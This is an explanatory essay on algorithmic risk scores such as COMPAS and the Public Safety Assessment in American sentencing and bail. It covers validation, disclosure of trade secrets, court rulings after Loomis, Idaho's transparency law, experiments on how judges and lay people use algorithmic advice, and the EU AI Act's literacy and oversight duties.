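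Risk scores used at sentencing are hard to validate locally, mostly because of timing. If a man is scored at 24 and leaves prison at 30, researchers begin to follow him six years after the score, and people tend to commit fewer crimes as they age. He may also have had treatment, or lost his job and his home. The judge needed to know what he would have done on probation, and his record after release is weak evidence of that.

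The people with the data and expertise to run a validation study often have a stake in the result. Northpointe tested its own product in Bernalillo County, and Wisconsin assigned its study to a research unit inside the department that had chosen the tool. In fiscal 2025, that department spent about $1.16 million from a single state fund on Northpointe's software. The results may still be right, and insiders may understand the records better than anyone else. But a judge can't easily check whether the researchers dropped inconvenient cases or picked the most flattering measure, so outside researchers should at least be able to repeat the analysis.

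Somebody also has to turn the results into figures that a judge can read next to the score, and tell her what period they cover. The department has been inconsistent about that period. Jackson told legislators in 2016 that the scores predicted reoffending within two years, but the department's 2017 report gave the period as three years.

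## Disclosing the method or excluding secret tools

A validation study measures how often people with a high score reoffend, but it doesn't show whether the tool scored a particular defendant correctly. To check that, someone has to see how the tool turned the defendant's answers into a score. Critics of *Loomis* have proposed either making developers disclose how their tools work or keeping secret tools out of court.

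### Four kinds of disclosure

People who call for transparency may want any of four things, and a defendant can have one without the others.

| What the defence sees | What it could find | What Loomis had |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant's answers and scores | A wrong answer, such as another man's arrest | Three scores, and 21 answers about his criminal history |
| The factors and their weights | A forbidden factor, or one that counts too heavily | Some factors from a public guide, but no weights |
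| The development data and validation results | A tool that its makers built or tested on people unlike the defendant | Studies from other states, but none from Wisconsin |
| Access for independent testing | How far the score moves when one answer changes | Nothing |

Letting the defence test a tool can partly substitute for disclosing its weights. An expert who can enter twelve prior arrests, then eleven, and compare the results learns how much an arrest counts without reading the formula. Rosenberg, Loomis's lawyer, complained that the defence had no way to test the tool's conclusions.

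Even the list of factors was unclear at Loomis's hearing. His expert, David Thompson, testified that only current age, age at first offence and criminal history determine the recidivism and violence scores. But according to Northpointe's guide, vocational education also counts towards the violence score. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023), a book chapter on using algorithms to decide how to treat people, reports from the company's public materials that the general recidivism score also uses vocational problems, criminal associates and drug use. One of the underlying questions asks how hard the person finds it to get a job above minimum wage. A defence lawyer would want the judge to know that poverty might be raising the score. Loomis's expert seems to have missed this, and the state called no witness who could have corrected him.

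A warning leaves the judge to correct the score herself, while disclosure gives much of that work to the defence, which has a reason to look for faults and can hire someone who understands statistics. The judge then has a specific objection to consider. With the Public Safety Assessment, for example, a lawyer who shows that two missed court dates on his client's record belong to another man can take four points off the client's total for the risk of missing court. A lawyer who finds the same kind of mistake in a COMPAS report can point it out, but can't say how much it affected the score.

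### Errors that stay hidden

*When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), by the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York. The parole board turned him down in 2016 after he received a high COMPAS score, despite a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. He found a mistake in one of the answers, but he didn't know how COMPAS weighted them, so he couldn't show what difference it made, and he couldn't persuade anyone to correct it. The board released him the next year with the faulty score still on file.

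A tool can also use facts that a judge may not legally consider. In *State of Iowa vs. Montez Javon Lamont Guise* (2018), one sentence of the presentence report covered the Iowa Risk Revised, a risk tool, which recommended intensive supervision for Guise. In his concurrence, Justice Appel asked whether the tool counted arrests or charges that had not led to a conviction. If it did, he wrote, "there would be a serious problem", because there is authority in Iowa that sentencing judges may not consider them. A judge who ignored such arrests in the file might still be counting them through the score. A validation study wouldn't reveal this, and the tool might even perform better in one as a result, since arrests without convictions can help predict later arrests.

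Secrecy misleads researchers as well. When Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker tried to reconstruct part of COMPAS for *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), they found that the scores did not seem to change linearly with age, although the company had said they did. If the relationship is curved, the difference between 20 and 25 may affect the score far more than the difference between 50 and 55, and a lawyer who relied on the company's description would misjudge how much a young client's age had raised his score.

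The finding also affects the argument about race. Rudin and colleagues think ProPublica made a wrong assumption about how COMPAS uses age when it compared black and white defendants of similar age and record. After they removed the age effect they had inferred, the scores didn't necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history. They also found many people with low scores despite long records, which suggests errors in the data. They inferred all of this without access to the formula, which would let researchers check much of it quickly.

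Sometimes disclosure exposes a factor that is objectionable even if it predicts well. The Opioid Risk Tool is a ten-item questionnaire that some doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe painkillers. According to *Supervising Automated Decisions*, it counts a history of sexual abuse before adolescence, but only if the patient is a woman. Because critics could read the questionnaire, they could object that this discriminates against women. The chapter adds that it is wrong to burden people because of what others did to them, since they had no chance to avoid it. The same objection applies to a sentencing tool that counts a parent's crimes, but a defendant can't raise it without knowing that the tool counts them.

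### The trade secret argument

A Northpointe executive said that the company does not release its algorithms because they are "certainly a core piece of our business", a remark that Brenner, Suk Gersen and colleagues (2020) quote in *Constitutional Dimensions of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*. A formula is expensive to develop but easy to copy, so companies would have less reason to develop better ones if rivals could see them. A company might add that defendants who knew the weights could tailor their answers, although that applies only to interview questions, not to arrest records.

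In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), Wexler answered the commercial argument for secrecy. Companies already disclose trade secrets in civil lawsuits, often to direct competitors, under protective orders that forbid anyone to use or share them outside the case. A criminal defendant is much less likely than a competitor to use the secret commercially. Wexler therefore thinks criminal courts should use the same orders and should not recognise a special privilege that lets companies withhold relevant evidence. Villasenor and Foggo also recommend protective orders for risk assessments at sentencing.

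Disclosure under a protective order is a good answer to the company's concern about secrecy, but it gives defendants limited help. A lawyer who found an error might be unable to tell other defendants' lawyers about it, so each of them would have to hire an expert to find it again. If the formula is public, everyone can use what one expert discovers. The company loses its secret under full publication, but a state can account for that in the price it pays for the tool.

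### Court rulings after *Loomis*

The Kansas Court of Appeals gave defendants a stronger right to see their own assessments in *State v. Walls* (2017). John Walls had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat and was due for probation, but a commercial questionnaire, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, rated him high-risk. His lawyer doubted the rating because Walls had no violent record and no drug or alcohol problem, and asked for the questions, the answers and the points for each item. The trial judge let Walls have only the cover page. State law required the judge to share "diagnostic" reports, but he thought only a medical provider could produce one.

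The appeal judges vacated the sentence. They held that the assessment was part of the presentence report, so the statute entitled the lawyer to see all of it. They also held that withholding it violated due process, because Walls couldn't challenge information the judge had to rely on.

*Walls* is only a partial answer to *Loomis*. It concerned who would supervise a man on probation, not whether he went to prison, and the court did not designate the opinion for publication, which limits its weight as precedent. The score was also decisive under Kansas law, because the judge could not have chosen the stricter kind of supervision without a rating of moderate or higher. The ruling expressly excludes proprietary material, which Walls hadn't requested. Still, it gave him the points for each item on the questionnaire, which Loomis never had. Because the questionnaire adds up these points, they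 show how much each answer counts. The *2024 Kansas Statutes* (2024) list the parties among the people who may see risk and needs assessments.

A Michigan appeals court agreed with the Wisconsin court in *People v. Younglove* (2019). According to Brenner and colleagues, the judges upheld the use of COMPAS at sentencing because the score was a non-binding recommendation that the trial judge was free to weigh as she chose. That reasoning makes disclosure seem less necessary, but it has the same weakness as in *Loomis*, because a judge's freedom to reject a score doesn't help a defendant who has no way to show her that she should.

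The three Iowa rulings of December 2018 decided less than people might assume. In *State of Iowa v. Sean David Gordon* (2018), the state's court of appeals had barred judges from considering risk tools at sentencing unless a statute or administrative rule specifically authorises them. It had reached a similar conclusion in the case of Guise, whom the trial judge had sent to prison for up to ten years although the prosecutor had recommended a suspended sentence. Those decisions would have gone well beyond *Loomis*, but they did not stand.

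The Iowa Supreme Court vacated them on procedural grounds. Guise hadn't argued that the tool lacked legal authority, and he had raised due process only on appeal, after telling the sentencing judge that she could rely on the report. The justices also thought the record was too thin to decide whether his lawyer had been ineffective, though he could bring that claim separately. *Buesing*, the other case, ended the same way. *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn't) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing*, a blog post, reports all three cases (American Judges Association, 2018).

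Later, in Eric Campbell's case, the Iowa Court of Appeals (2021) held that state law allows risk tools at sentencing as "pertinent information". The court did not decide Campbell's due process claim because, again, nobody had objected in the trial court.

### Idaho's law on pretrial tools

The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) settled for pretrial tools what those judges had left open for sentencing. It provides for all four kinds of disclosure. Anyone may inspect, audit and test the documents and data that a developer used to build or validate a tool. If a court has considered a score, a party to the case may review all the calculations and data behind it. Developers and users can't invoke trade secrets to block discovery of the materials used to build or validate a tool.

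Idaho was the first state to pass such a law, according to the privacy group EPIC in *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019). The final House vote was 60 to 0, according to the Idaho Legislature, after the Senate had passed the bill 33 to 0. The law took effect on 1 July 2019 and is still in the state's code.

The law covers only tools that inform decisions about bail or conditions of release, so it wouldn't help a defendant in Loomis's position at sentencing. Like California's law on validation, it sets no minimum level of accuracy. It entitles defendants to see the calculations behind their own scores, but its ban on trade secret claims doesn't expressly mention those calculations, so a developer might argue that the ban doesn't cover them.

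### Whether anyone would check

Disclosure works only if somebody examines what the developer discloses. Most defendants can't pay an expert, and lawyers who represent the poor have little time to learn statistics. The Iowa cases suggest that lack of access isn't the only obstacle. By 2017 critics had published a lot about risk tools, and Justice Appel wrote that a reasonably competent lawyer should have known the main objections. Guise's lawyer raised none of them at sentencing. Appel acknowledged that this might have been a tactical choice, since the report mentioned the tool only in passing.

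Poor defendants benefit much more from public disclosure than from a right to request documents. A university researcher or a public defender's office could test a published tool once, and any lawyer could then quote the result. But publication doesn't guarantee that judges will take notice. Virginia has published its sentencing tool for years, yet some of its judges knew nothing about how it worked.

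Seeing how a tool works doesn't necessarily help people spot its mistakes, either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked lay people to predict the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Some could see the model's factors and weights, while others saw only its prediction. Seeing the workings of a simple model helped people guess what it would predict. But people who saw the workings were worse at noticing the model's large errors on unusual apartments, perhaps because the extra information distracted them.

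That is a good reason not to print the COMPAS formula in a presentence report and expect the judge to use it. It applies less to experts who can spend weeks testing a tool, and the case for disclosure depends mainly on them.

### Admissibility review

At a trial, the side that offers expert evidence has to show that it is reliable, so the defence doesn't have to find a fault in it first. Wisconsin adopted this test from *Daubert* in 2011. Rosenberg argued that COMPAS would fail the test but conceded that it might not apply at sentencing, and Bradley set the argument aside for that reason.

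COMPAS might have passed, since researchers in New York and Florida had tested its scores without seeing the formula. A judge could have accepted those studies, or decided that they didn't show the tool worked in Wisconsin. But the state would have needed a witness to defend the tool, and Loomis's lawyer could have questioned that witness before the sentence instead of calling his own expert afterwards. Such a hearing for every defendant would be expensive, but a state could review each tool once and repeat the review when the tool or the evidence changed.

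The proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 wouldn't apply to risk scores used in sentencing or bail decisions. The National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025) explains that the rule would make machine-generated evidence meet the standard for expert testimony when a party offers it without an expert. A COMPAS score that arrives as an attachment is almost exactly that kind of evidence, but the federal rules of evidence, apart from those on privilege, don't apply to sentencing or bail decisions. Rule 707 also wouldn't bind state courts, which sentence most American defendants.

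The rule is also unlikely to take effect soon. The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules received more than 70 written comments on the proposal, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026), and decided in May 2026 not to advance it. In June, the committee that oversees the advisory committee sent the rule back for revision and further study, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported that the advisory committee planned to hold a small conference on the draft in the autumn.

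### Excluding secret tools

The Harvard comment, *State v. Loomis*, proposed either excluding tools "that keep their methodology secret" or limiting the use of risk tools until more studies exist. The first remedy addresses secrecy, and the second addresses a lack of evidence. A good Wisconsin validation study of COMPAS would meet the demand for more evidence, but the tool's method would still be secret. A county could also publish a new checklist in full without any evidence that it worked.

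*Supervising Automated Decisions* makes a fuller case for excluding secret tools. It argues that a judge who doesn't know the reasons for a prediction can't give it the right weight, so her supervision can't make up for an unfit tool. This is too strong as a general rule, because people rely sensibly on thermometers they couldn't explain, knowing how accurate thermometers are. But the argument works better for sentencing, because a judge can't learn from a tool's good track record how much of the score repeats information already in the file.

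Defenders of risk tools reply that a judge's unaided prediction is secret too. The Harvard comment acknowledges that before risk scores, judges relied on intuition and could impose a harsher sentence because of an "unspoken clinical prediction". Bradley similarly wrote in *Loomis* that decisions about treatment and supervision had often depended on a judge's intuition or an officer's standard practice. Experts cannot test a judge's intuition by changing one fact and repeating the prediction.

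Human predictions are also often less accurate. *Supervising Automated Decisions* describes a 1943 experiment in which the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared a formula with counsellors at predicting the grades of 162 new college students. The formula used only school rank and an aptitude test, while the counsellors also had interviews, personality tests and other information. The formula did slightly better. School rank and the aptitude test accounted for 31% of the variation in grades but 49% of the variation in the counsellors' predictions. The counsellors gave those two measures too much weight and made no systematic use of the other information.

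These are good arguments for using a statistical tool, but not for using a secret one. The PSA's points and Virginia's sentencing worksheet are both public. Brenner and colleagues also cite a Dartmouth study that found COMPAS no better at predicting reoffending than a formula that uses only the defendant's age and number of prior offences. If that holds in Wisconsin, a court that replaced COMPAS with a published tool would lose little or no accuracy. Northpointe could keep COMPAS in use in court by publishing the weights.

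Excluding secret tools would hurt defendants with low scores, who would lose evidence that can help a judge justify leniency. If a state tried to avoid this by letting judges see secret scores only when they were low, judges would soon learn that a missing score meant a medium or high one. They might then react as some Virginia judges seem to have reacted to an unticked box.

A pause on using the scores until more studies exist would need to end on a stated condition. The Harvard comment doesn't say how many studies would be enough, or whether one from California would count. A court could, for example, bar the scores from sentencing until the state published a local validation study. The pause needn't delay the research, because Wisconsin's corrections department could keep scoring people for its own purposes and leave the scores out of presentence reports. The Dane County researchers did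 something similar when they calculated the PSA for defendants whose scores the judge never saw.

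## Training judges, changing how scores are shown and requiring reasons

Even if a state tests a tool well and publishes it, a judge still has to decide what to do with the score. A court system could train her to interpret it, change what the report shows her and when, or make her explain what the score contributed to her decision. Apart from the warning itself, *Loomis* relied only on a weak duty to give reasons.

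### Training

An afternoon of training could fill some gaps in judges' knowledge, such as that an AUC of 0.71 doesn't mean 71% accuracy, or that a low-risk rating in Virginia is more informative about a drug offender than about a thief. Courts have done little of this training. Virginia's judges received almost none on a tool they had used for years, and the pandemic disrupted Pennsylvania's training campaign. Good evidence on whether training changes judges' decisions is hard to find. Most of the existing evidence covers judges' knowledge of a tool or their attitudes toward it, and the experiments on warnings showed that people can change their opinion of a tool without changing their decisions.

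Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, interviewed eight state judges who regularly used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) at bail. One judge couldn't see why a young man with no criminal record had scored 2 out of 6 for new crime, and seemed to think the tool was counting the current charge. The score probably reflected his age, because the PSA adds points for youth. A short course could clear up that kind of misunderstanding, and the judge could then decide whether youth should count against this defendant.

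But training can also teach deference. Another of the eight judges said that officials had asked judges to "go with the recommendations of the PSA" because the officials wanted to assess how well the tool worked. The judge often did so even when a recommended condition seemed a lot to ask of the defendant. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that developed the PSA, says that judges remain free to depart from the recommendations. Whether judges believe that depends greatly on who runs the training, which is often the agency that chose the tool.

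### Eight judges and a hypothetical record

The interviews were mainly meant to test counterfactual explanations, which show how a tool's output would change if one fact about the defendant were different. For example, a judge might be told that the PSA would recommend stricter conditions if the defendant had missed one more court date. In theory, this helps her see how firmly the facts support a recommendation. If one old missed date separates "release with a monthly phone call" from "electronic monitoring", she may want to ask why he missed it.

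Yacoby and colleagues gave the judges invented defendants based on real cases from an Iowa county. Each judge read the defendant's details and the PSA's recommendation, thought aloud, and chose release conditions. The researchers then showed the judge the counterfactual explanations and asked whether the decision should change. The interviews lasted about an hour, and the judges completed 4.4 cases on average.

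At first the judges took the hypothetical facts for real ones. One saw an explanation with a single missed court date instead of two and asked whether that was now the defendant's record. Another reached "an impasse" because one box described changes that would make the recommendation stricter and the other described changes that would make it more lenient, and the two couldn't both be true of the same man. In a real courtroom, a judge who made this mistake might detain someone for a conviction he doesn't have.

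Once the judges understood that nothing about the defendant had changed, they kept their original decisions. After seeing this with the first four judges, the researchers suspected that their own instructions were to blame, so they gave the other four a live presentation with examples of how to use the explanations. They also asked those judges to explain the idea back, and nearly all did so well. But the second group still misread the explanations in actual cases and then ignored them.

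The researchers suggest that legal training was part of the problem. Lawyers learn to ask whether a victim would have been hurt if the defendant had acted differently, but not what a formula would have produced if the defendant had been someone else.

The judges had a point, because knowing that another conviction would raise a man's score doesn't show that his present score is wrong. But the explanations also showed how close he was to a cut-off, which is useful. In the mid-Atlantic city described earlier, a defendant just above a cut-off was much more likely to be in jail than one just below it, although their risks were almost the same. A judge who knew that a defendant had barely crossed the cut-off would have good reason to give the label less weight. Only one of the eight judges came close to making this point, saying that a large jump caused by a single factor would raise doubts about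 "the underlying math".

A study of eight volunteers from two states can't show how judges in general would respond. Even if 30% of judges would have changed a decision, a random sample of eight would include none of them about 6% of the time. The study is stronger evidence about the confusion, because all eight judges made the same mistake. It tested a brief lesson and one unfamiliar kind of explanation, so it isn't evidence against longer training in simpler skills, such as reading a table of local reoffending rates.

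### Percentages and counts

A report can sometimes include the statistical calculations that a judge would otherwise need training to do. The first invented tool in the opening section can be described in percentages: 40% of defendants reoffend, and the tool labels as high risk 67.5% of those who reoffend and 30% of those who don't. Few people could work out from these figures how likely a defendant labeled high risk is to reoffend.

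Of the 450 people with the label, 270 reoffend, which is 60%. Psychologists call counts like these natural frequencies. They make the percentage easier to work out because each number already reflects how common reoffending is, so the reader doesn't have to factor in the base rate separately.

Ulrich Hoffrage, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues tested this on legal professionals and advanced law students in research published in *Science* in 2000. Participants read criminal case files in which a DNA sample matched the defendant, and estimated the chance that he was the source. With percentages, 13% of the professionals and under 1% of the students got the right answer. With natural frequencies, which are expressed as counts, 68% and 44% did. The format also changed verdicts. Among the professionals, 55% would have convicted after reading percentages, compared with 33% after reading natural frequencies.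 Warnings had no such effect on decisions in the experiments described earlier.

The benefit for risk scores would probably be smaller. The lawyers had to combine several figures, but a presentence report can give the result directly, as "60% of people with this label reoffended". Restating that as "60 of every 100" saves the judge no arithmetic and may make the risk feel greater. In an experiment that Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor published in 2000, clinicians decided whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. When they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing violence, 21% refused to discharge him. When they read that 20 of every 100 similar patients would be violent, 41% refused. The likely reason is that a count makes readers picture attacks. A report could balance this by also giving the number who did not reoffend.

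Counts would help most with the overlap between the score and what the judge already knows, which neither the warning nor a single percentage addresses. Suppose that of every 100 Wisconsin men with a defendant's age and record, 45 reoffend, and that of every 100 such men who also have a high COMPAS score, 50 do. A judge who saw both figures would know that the score should change her estimate only a little, because she had already considered most of what it measures. The state would need a local validation study to produce those numbers.

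### Showing the score only when it helps

A more radical change is to withhold some scores. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) recruited 1,096 people through Mechanical Turk to predict whether defendants released before trial would break their release terms. Each person assessed 50 defendants, rating each one's risk from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

One group received no advice. People in the other groups first made their own prediction, which they could revise if they were then shown an algorithm's estimate. One of these groups always saw the estimate. For another, a second model determined whether it was shown. The researchers had trained this model on 6,250 earlier human predictions to identify cases in which the algorithm was likely to be more accurate than the person. It showed the estimate 37% of the time.

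The researchers scored each prediction as 1 minus the square of its error. Someone who predicts a 30% risk scores 0.91 if the defendant keeps to his terms and 0.51 if he breaks them. The researchers also counted any prediction above 30% as a high-risk label to calculate the error rates in the table.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score | Share of compliant defendants rated high risk | Share of violators rated low risk |
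|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 53% | 36% |
| At random times | 0.755 | 39% | 44% |
| Always | 0.770 | 38% | 42% |
| When the second model expected it to help | 0.781 | 23% | 51% |
| Whenever it was in fact more accurate | 0.825 | 20% | 38% |

The last row shows an upper limit that no court could reach, because doing so would require knowing what each defendant will do. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

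Selective advice was significantly better than constant advice, but the gain of 0.011 was small compared with the 0.051 gained from constant advice over none. People with selective advice wrongly rated far fewer compliant defendants as high risk, but missed more of the violators. About a third of the defendants broke their terms, so people made roughly 32 mistakes per 100 defendants with selective advice and 39 with constant advice. Rating everybody low risk would have produced about 33. Whether this change in mistakes is an improvement depends on how a court weighs needless detention against missed violations.

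People also followed advice more closely when they saw it less often. With selective advice they moved 81% of the way from their own prediction to the algorithm's, compared with 32% when they always saw it. Choosing cases where the algorithm was likely to be right may explain little of this increase, because a group that saw the estimate at random times moved 77% of the way. Noti and Chen suspect that people get used to constant advice and value rare advice more. If so, a judge who seldom sees a score might trust it too much when she does.

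Courts would have other difficulties with this design. The second model uses the judge's own prediction as an input, so she would have to record one in every case. She would soon learn that a missing score meant that the system's prediction matched hers or that the system had rated hers as better. A defendant with a low score would want his lawyer to be able to use it, even if the second model had rated it as unhelpful to the judge. In a criminal case, somebody would also have to disclose and defend the model used to hide the score.

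### Deciding before seeing the score

A much simpler option would be to show every score, but only after the judge has reached a provisional view. Noti and Chen report that this order produced the most accurate predictions in an earlier bail experiment. But when they reanalysed its data, they found that people's first answer was closer to the truth than the algorithm's in 36% of predictions. In about a third of those cases, roughly one in nine of all predictions, seeing the algorithm's estimate then made their answer worse.

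Having judges answer before they see the score doesn't make warnings work either, as Engel and Grgić-Hlača's bail experiment showed. It is useful because it limits the score's influence, which was much weaker in the experiments where people answered first.

Even an answer given before seeing the algorithm's score may not stay independent of the algorithm for long. The algorithm in Noti and Chen's experiment never estimated a risk of zero. People without advice predicted zero 10.5% of the time, and those predictions were more accurate than usual. People who always saw the algorithm's estimate almost stopped predicting zero, even in the predictions they made before seeing it. They had learned to imitate the algorithm, including one of its weaknesses. A judge who has read COMPAS scores for ten years may also imitate the tool when she makes her own estimate before seeing the score.

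For sentencing, though, this order fits *Loomis* well, since judges may use the scores to set conditions of supervision but not to decide how severe a sentence should be. Wisconsin could put the COMPAS pages in a separate envelope or file, which the judge would open after writing down the length of the sentence. She would then not have to disregard a number she had already seen, which judges often fail to do. The prosecutor's recommendation might still reflect the score, so the separation would work only if both lawyers also received the score late.

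### What the duty to give reasons requires

A judge who has to justify a decision may examine the evidence more carefully, and an appeal court can check her reasons. *Loomis* requires her to explain the factors, other than the COMPAS score, that independently support the sentence, but not what the score added to her decision.

Nearly every felony file contains factors that could support a range of sentences. Suppose a judge would have imposed four years based on the offence and the defendant's record, but imposes six because of a high risk score. The seriousness of the offence and the length of the record support either term, so she can truthfully list them and comply with a rule requiring reasons without explaining why she chose the longer one. A careful list also makes the sentence harder to challenge, because the state can cite it as proof that the score didn't matter.

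A judge who says too much about the score at the hearing can defend the sentence later by stating that it would have been the same without the score, as Judge Horne did in Loomis's case. Nobody can test such a statement, and even an honest judge can get it wrong. People are often poor at recalling what influenced them, and a judge answering a motion for resentencing already knows which sentence she has to defend.

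Wisconsin doesn't demand much explanation from sentencing judges in general. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's case blog reports a 2015 appeal, *State v. Gaddis*, in which the sentencing judge admitted that his explanation "could have been more extensive". The appeals court upheld the sentence anyway.

### Later appeals in Wisconsin

No published Wisconsin decision seems to have given a defendant a new sentencing hearing because the warning was missing or the judge had misused a COMPAS score. Many appeals end in unpublished opinions, so a successful one may have attracted little notice. But the appeals that deal with risk scores suggest why success would be rare.

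The appeal court tolerated how judges used COMPAS even before *Loomis*. The tool's needs section identifies problems that treatment or supervision might address. In *State v. Samsa* (2015), the public defender's blog reports, the judge treated those needs as a sign that the defendant was dangerous, and the appeal court found no error. A similar use worried Loomis's expert, who accepted that COMPAS could identify treatment needs but not that it should decide who goes to prison.

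The warning hasn't led defence lawyers to see such complaints as promising. In *State v. Brandon A. Jones*, which the Wisconsin Court of Appeals decided after *Loomis*, Jones's own lawyer filed a no-merit report, a statement that an appeal would raise no arguable issue. The court itself took up the trial judge's reference to a COMPAS report, along with the points Jones raised in reply to his lawyer.

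Wisconsin's due process rule also lets defendants argue that a judge relied on inaccurate information. A defendant has to show that the information was wrong and that the judge actually relied on it, and the state can still save the sentence by showing that the error was harmless. In the Wisconsin Court of Appeals case *State v. Thor L. Jepsen*, the presentence report had overstated the defendant's score on the Static-99R, a risk tool for sex offenders. Correct scoring moved him from low-moderate risk to low. The trial judge accepted that the report was wrong but refused to resentence him, on the ground that the sentence would have been the same with the right score. Loomis's sentence was saved by the same assurance, which the trial judge in Jepsen's case found sufficient even though the score was known to be wrong.

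A defendant may instead argue that a new risk assessment is a "new factor", meaning an important fact that the judge didn't know at sentencing. Keith Talley tried this after his probation for a sexual assault was revoked and a judge sentenced him to ten years of confinement. The corrections department had recommended five or six years, and its summary had put him at average risk on the Static-99R. A psychologist later scored him below average on the same tool. The trial judge held that the psychologist's report and testimony were opinions and therefore couldn't be a new factor. The Wisconsin Court of Appeals also found no new factor in *State v. Keith A. Talley* (2025).

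It is unclear whether a bad score produced Talley's long sentence. The psychologist thought that other factors, of a kind that treatment could change, raised his overall risk to above average. The judge had also spoken about Talley's approaches to girls and his failure in treatment, and wanted a sentence long enough for age to make him less dangerous. But the case shows how little a list of reasons can reveal, since a judge who calls a man dangerous may have based that partly on a score without mentioning it.

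These obstacles also arise in cases that don't involve risk scores. In 2020 the state's supreme court denied Donavinn Coffee resentencing after he argued that the judge had relied on inaccurate information and that the error wasn't harmless. Ziegler (2020) wrote the lead opinion, and Ann Walsh Bradley, who had written *Loomis*, dissented with two other justices.

Some defendants win such appeals, usually over a plain factual mistake. *Defense win! Trial court relied on inaccurate information at sentencing* (Wisconsin State Public Defender, 2019) describes a case in which a baby died while sleeping beside her parents. The prosecutor told the judge that synthetic marijuana might have caused the death, although the medical examiner had attested that it hadn't. The father, Vaylan Morris, had a document that contradicted a specific statement, but a defendant who thinks a secret formula overstated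 his risk has no such document.

### A fuller record

Justice Abrahamson's proposal that judges discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record would improve on this. A judge who had to describe the score aloud might reveal that she had misread it, for example by treating a COMPAS 8 as an 80% chance of reoffending. The defence could correct her before she passed sentence, or appeal afterwards.

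A juvenile whom the Wisconsin Court of Appeals (2021) called Tanner argued on appeal that a judge had misinterpreted his total on the J-SOAP-II, a risk tool for young people who have committed sexual offences, when ordering him to register as a sex offender. He supported the claim with two reports from a psychologist. An appeal of this kind needs some sign in the record of how the judge read the score, and the duty in *Loomis* to list factors other than the score wouldn't produce one.

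A discussion of strengths and weaknesses could still become a formula that judges recite in every case. It would also leave out the comparison an appeal court most needs, between the sentence with the score and the sentence without it. A provisional decision, recorded before the judge sees the score, would provide that comparison. If the judge had recorded a sentence of four years before opening the COMPAS pages and then imposed six, the state would have to explain the difference. If she had recorded six, the defendant would know that the score hadn't lengthened his sentence, and the court wouldn't need to rely on her saying so seventeen months later.

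Such a record might lead judges to write vague provisional decisions to protect themselves from appeal, or to stick to their first figure when the new information gave them a good reason to be more lenient. Nobody appears to have tested the procedure with sentencing judges, although it would be easy to try in a few counties.

### Rules that combine these measures

Since February 2025, Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act has required organisations that supply or use AI systems to make sure their staff have enough "AI literacy". The Act defines this as the skills, knowledge and understanding to use such systems in an informed way and recognise their risks. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (Gültekin-Várkonyi, 2025) explains that the duty covers AI systems at every level of risk, and that the Act treats those that help judges establish facts or apply the law as high-risk.

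Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, override them, and stay aware of automation bias. These duties were originally to start in August 2026 in fields such as justice, but the EU has since moved to postpone them to December 2027.

A European judge might therefore get more help than a Wisconsin judge, since the Act requires both training and a system she can understand. But the Act, like *Loomis*, assumes that people who know about a bias can resist it. The German legal professionals who rolled loaded dice had every reason to ignore the number, but it still affected their sentences. The literacy duty is also vague about what training should cover. According to Gültekin-Várkonyi, the EU's AI Office won't set requirements for particular fields because the right training depends on the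 context, and the European Commission's public collection of good practice contained no example from a legal AI system. She proposes a questionnaire that courts and law firms could use to assess bias, explanations and costs for themselves.

The Act may not cover some tools. Gültekin-Várkonyi notes that simple rule-based systems may not meet the legal definition of AI, even though they can affect people just as much. A checklist like the PSA, which adds up points for age and missed court dates, might fall outside that definition.

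American courts have no equivalent law, but the Council on Criminal Justice, a policy research organisation, has published voluntary guidance. In March 2026 its AI task force released a framework with steps for agencies to decide whether to buy a tool and how to use it. In September it added three worked examples, which Roberts (2026) introduces in *Critical Case Studies*. They cover police reports that AI drafts from body-camera recordings, public defenders' use of general-purpose AI, and tools that classify state prisoners.

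The framework is based on the idea that the same technology raises different questions depending on who uses it, for what purpose, and with how much capacity for oversight. This fits COMPAS well, since a score good enough for assigning a treatment programme may not be good enough for deciding whether a man goes to prison. But none of the three examples involves a judge, and all are hypothetical, so they provide no evidence that following the steps changes anyone's decisions. A corrections department could carefully follow the guidance on classifying prisoners and still attach the same scores to its presentence reports.
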